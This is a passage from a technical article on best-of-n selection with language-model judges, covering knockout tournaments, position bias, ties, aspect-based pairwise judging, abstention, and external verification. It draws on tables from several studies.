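| Candidates | Rounds | Final accuracy, c = 0.8 | Final accuracy, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 4 | 12% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 8 | 54% | 0.3% |

With the worse judge, writing 256 solutions and comparing them gives a less accurate answer than writing one.

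Chen and colleagues prove that accuracy on a problem approaches 100% as a developer adds candidates, provided that the model has some chance of writing a right answer and the judge does better than a coin flip on every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer. Failures fall faster if the developer also adds comparisons per match.

The second condition is hard to meet, as the paper acknowledges. A single wrong answer that usually beats right ones violates it, and high average accuracy can hide such cases. For example, a judge that is right on 80% of pairs might be perfect on 60% of problems and guess on the rest. A lone right answer among 16 would then win about 63% of the time, and repeating the comparisons would not help on the problems where the judge guesses.

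In the paper's experiments, two open models of about 70 billion parameters took turns writing and judging answers. Their accuracy on GPQA rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On problems that seemed to meet both conditions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparison works best when the judge can check two lines of reasoning. When the answer depends on a fact the judge lacks, its choice may be no better than chance.

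They also tested a league, which, like V1-Infer, ranks candidates by win rate and eliminates none. The league succeeds only if some right answer has a higher average win rate than every wrong one. Either this condition or the knockout's can hold without the other. The league and the knockout had similar accuracy on the same candidates.

### Winners between nearly equal answers

General-purpose judges usually name a winner even when two answers are close. In Landesberg's test on chat answers, GPT-5 gave some pairs equal scores even though their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in these pairs, it named a winner 97.9% of the time. Its accuracy on these pairs was 78.5% overall, but ranged from 94.1% when the reference scores were far apart to 66.3% when they were close. If every match were that close, the best of 16 answers would win all four rounds of a knockout only 19%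 of the time.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and for 28% of the questions, more than a fifth did. When the models scored the answers separately, the average difference was only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. It took 11 comparisons to reproduce the 50-trial majority with 95% probability. The study covers only 29 tasks, with pairs chosen to be close in quality. Because it shuffled the order of the answers, some of the instability may come from their position.

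An unstable choice between two equally good answers does little harm. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that researchers therefore give too much weight to inconsistency on such pairs. They had six small models rank school texts and student essays by comparing them in pairs, in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the school-text pairs that were far apart in quality, but on only 66% of the close ones. Across the six models, consistency on distant pairs strongly predicted how well the final ranking matched human ratings, but consistency on close pairs hardly did.

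That argument suits texts whose quality varies by degree, but it applies less well to programs or proofs. Two programs may look almost identical even though only one handles an empty input correctly. The judge will treat them as a close pair, but if it picks the wrong one, the final answer is incorrect. Later rounds of a tournament contain more of these close pairs because the weakest candidates have already been eliminated.

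### The order of the answers and surface appeal

Judges can also prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the rate at which a judge chose the first answer differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen3-8B. Stronger models generally had less position bias, but not always. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2's verdicts were inconsistent on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order of the answers was swapped. However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. The effect depends on both the judge and the task, so developers need to measure it in the setting where they plan to use the judge.

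Comparison may also draw attention to the wrong differences. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested older models as judges on two sets of answer pairs. One set contains ordinary answers to chat questions, and the other contains adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instructions and the other looks better but does not. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judges agreed with people. In the combined method, the judge analyzes each answer alone, then reads both analyses before comparing the answers.

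| Judge | Adversarial, absolute | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, combined | Ordinary, absolute | Ordinary, pairwise | Ordinary, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Pairwise judging was less accurate than judging each answer alone on the adversarial pairs, but more accurate on the ordinary ones. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the adversarial pairs, it chose the better-looking wrong answer so often that its accuracy fell well below 50%. At that level, adding candidates to a knockout makes it less accurate. With GPT-4o, the disadvantage of pairwise judging on these pairs shrank to two percentage points.

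Differences in scoring may explain some of the reversal. On the adversarial pairs, the absolute judges' scores were averages weighted by token probabilities, and such averages rarely tie. On the ordinary pairs, the judges named a single level, so ties probably lowered their results.

Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that led to a wrong pairwise verdict, and in 64 the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it then chose. Having the judge analyze each answer separately before choosing restored most of the accuracy lost on the adversarial pairs.

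### Swapped order, ties and separate aspects

Judging each pair in both orders reveals position bias but doubles the number of judgments. Guan and Du keep a judge's preference only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise choose at random. This matters for their tournaments because one of their judges, GPT-5-mini, picked the first solution only about a third of the time when comparing solutions by GPT-5.2. Swapping the order doesn't help when a judge favors a wrong answer for its polish, because the judge will choose that answer in either position.

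If ties are allowed, the judge doesn't have to invent a difference between two answers. However, a tie doesn't show whether both answers are right or both are wrong, and a knockout tournament must still advance one of them.

Guan and Du's main remedy is to have five judges each compare a different aspect of the solutions. For contest math, the aspects cover unit conversions, domain knowledge, edge cases and two ways of checking general correctness. A judge may vote for neither solution if it has no preference, and the solution with more votes advances.

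The table shows the percentage of problems solved by this method and three others, each choosing among eight candidates. The absolute version uses the same aspects but has the judges approve or reject each solution on its own. The general version asks five times per match which solution is better. In the chess task, the model must name a legal square for a piece to move to.

| Task and model | Majority voting | Absolute, by aspect | Pairwise, general | Pairwise, by aspect |
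|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-5.2 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| HLE, GPT-5.2 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Chess moves, GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| HMMT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |

Pairwise judging by aspect came first in every row. Across the study, it beat voting, a reward model and absolute judging by aspect in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. But general pairwise judging did worse than absolute judging by aspect in all five rows. On AIME, dividing the comparison into aspects added 13 points, while switching from absolute to pairwise judging with the same aspects added 5. The instructions seem to have mattered more than the number of solutions in the prompt.

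The pairwise method also used more computation than the absolute one. Eight candidates require seven matches, each with five judges and two orders, which makes 70 calls with two solutions in each. Absolute judging takes 40 calls with one solution in each. The extra computation could explain some of the gain, and the lead on HMMT with GPT-5.2 is only three problems.

Different instructions make the votes less repetitive, but all five still come from the same model. If the model lacks a fact the solutions depend on, none of the aspects will supply it.

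### Rejecting every candidate

Allowing ties or judging by aspect can improve the choice of a winner, but neither helps when every candidate is wrong. The simplest remedy is to let the judge answer that none is correct, though models may not use this option reliably. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), accuracy fell sharply when "None of the Above" replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions. The models tested are old, but developers should still check that a judge can reject batches with no right answer before relying on it to do so.

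Rho and Lee's reward model learns from annotators' rejections. It lets a system sample answers in small batches and stop as soon as one scores above a chosen threshold. If the budget runs out first, the system can abstain or pass the question to a person.

The training data has to keep the natural share of rejections. Suppose annotators reject every candidate for 10% of prompts, and a developer repeats those examples until they make up half of the data. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. An answer that annotators would choose over rejection nine times in ten would then score zero, the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable.

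A system can also compare candidates first and then have an absolute judge check the winner. In the opening example, a perfect comparer returns a right answer on 28% of problems and a wrong one on 72%. Suppose each winner is then checked by the absolute judge from the base-rate calculation, which accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. The system returns a right answer on 25% of problems and a wrong one on 11%, and it abstains on 64%. About 70% of the answers it returns are right, compared with 11% of those the same judge accepts when it checks random candidates. The percentage is higher because right answers are much more common among the winners than among random candidates.

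This calculation is optimistic, even apart from assuming a perfect comparer. A wrong winner is often the most convincing of the wrong answers, so the judge will probably accept more than 15% of wrong winners. If it accepts 40%, fewer than half of the returned answers are right.

A stricter check can help. In their olympiad system, Moshkov and colleagues accept a proof only if it passes all 16 judgements, eight from each of two versions of their model. Requiring only 14 approvals raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 1% to 17% and let in one wrong proof for each additional right one. Adding eight judgements from a third version removed two more proofs, both correct.

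That system can be strict because rejecting a correct proof only delays the result. The proof stays in the pool for refinement, and the system can still submit it if no proof passes. Submitting an unapproved proof makes sense in a contest, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. In other settings, abstaining may be better.

### Evidence from outside the comparison

A high score from the judge that picked an answer is weak evidence that the answer is good. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had one model choose the best of 64 replies to people seeking advice, and a second model score the same choices. The improvement in quality was only 56% as large by the second model's scores as by the first's. The improvement in how closely replies matched a human adviser's approach was only 28% as large. The gap widened as the number of candidates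 grew. A final check is therefore more useful if it doesn't share the selector's mistakes, although a second judge may share some of them.

Running a program, calculating a number exactly or looking up a fact can expose a mistake that every candidate and judge has made. These checks can therefore show that all the candidates are wrong, which a ranking cannot do. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because tests also accept some wrong answers, for example when they miss the one input on which a program fails.

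If no such test exists and the judge is a capable model, it may do better to solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that selection was worth the compute only when the judge was clearly stronger than the model that wrote the candidates, the two came from different families, and majority voting left room for improvement. When reading the candidates added nothing to what the judge could do alone, having it answer directly was more accurate and took less compute.
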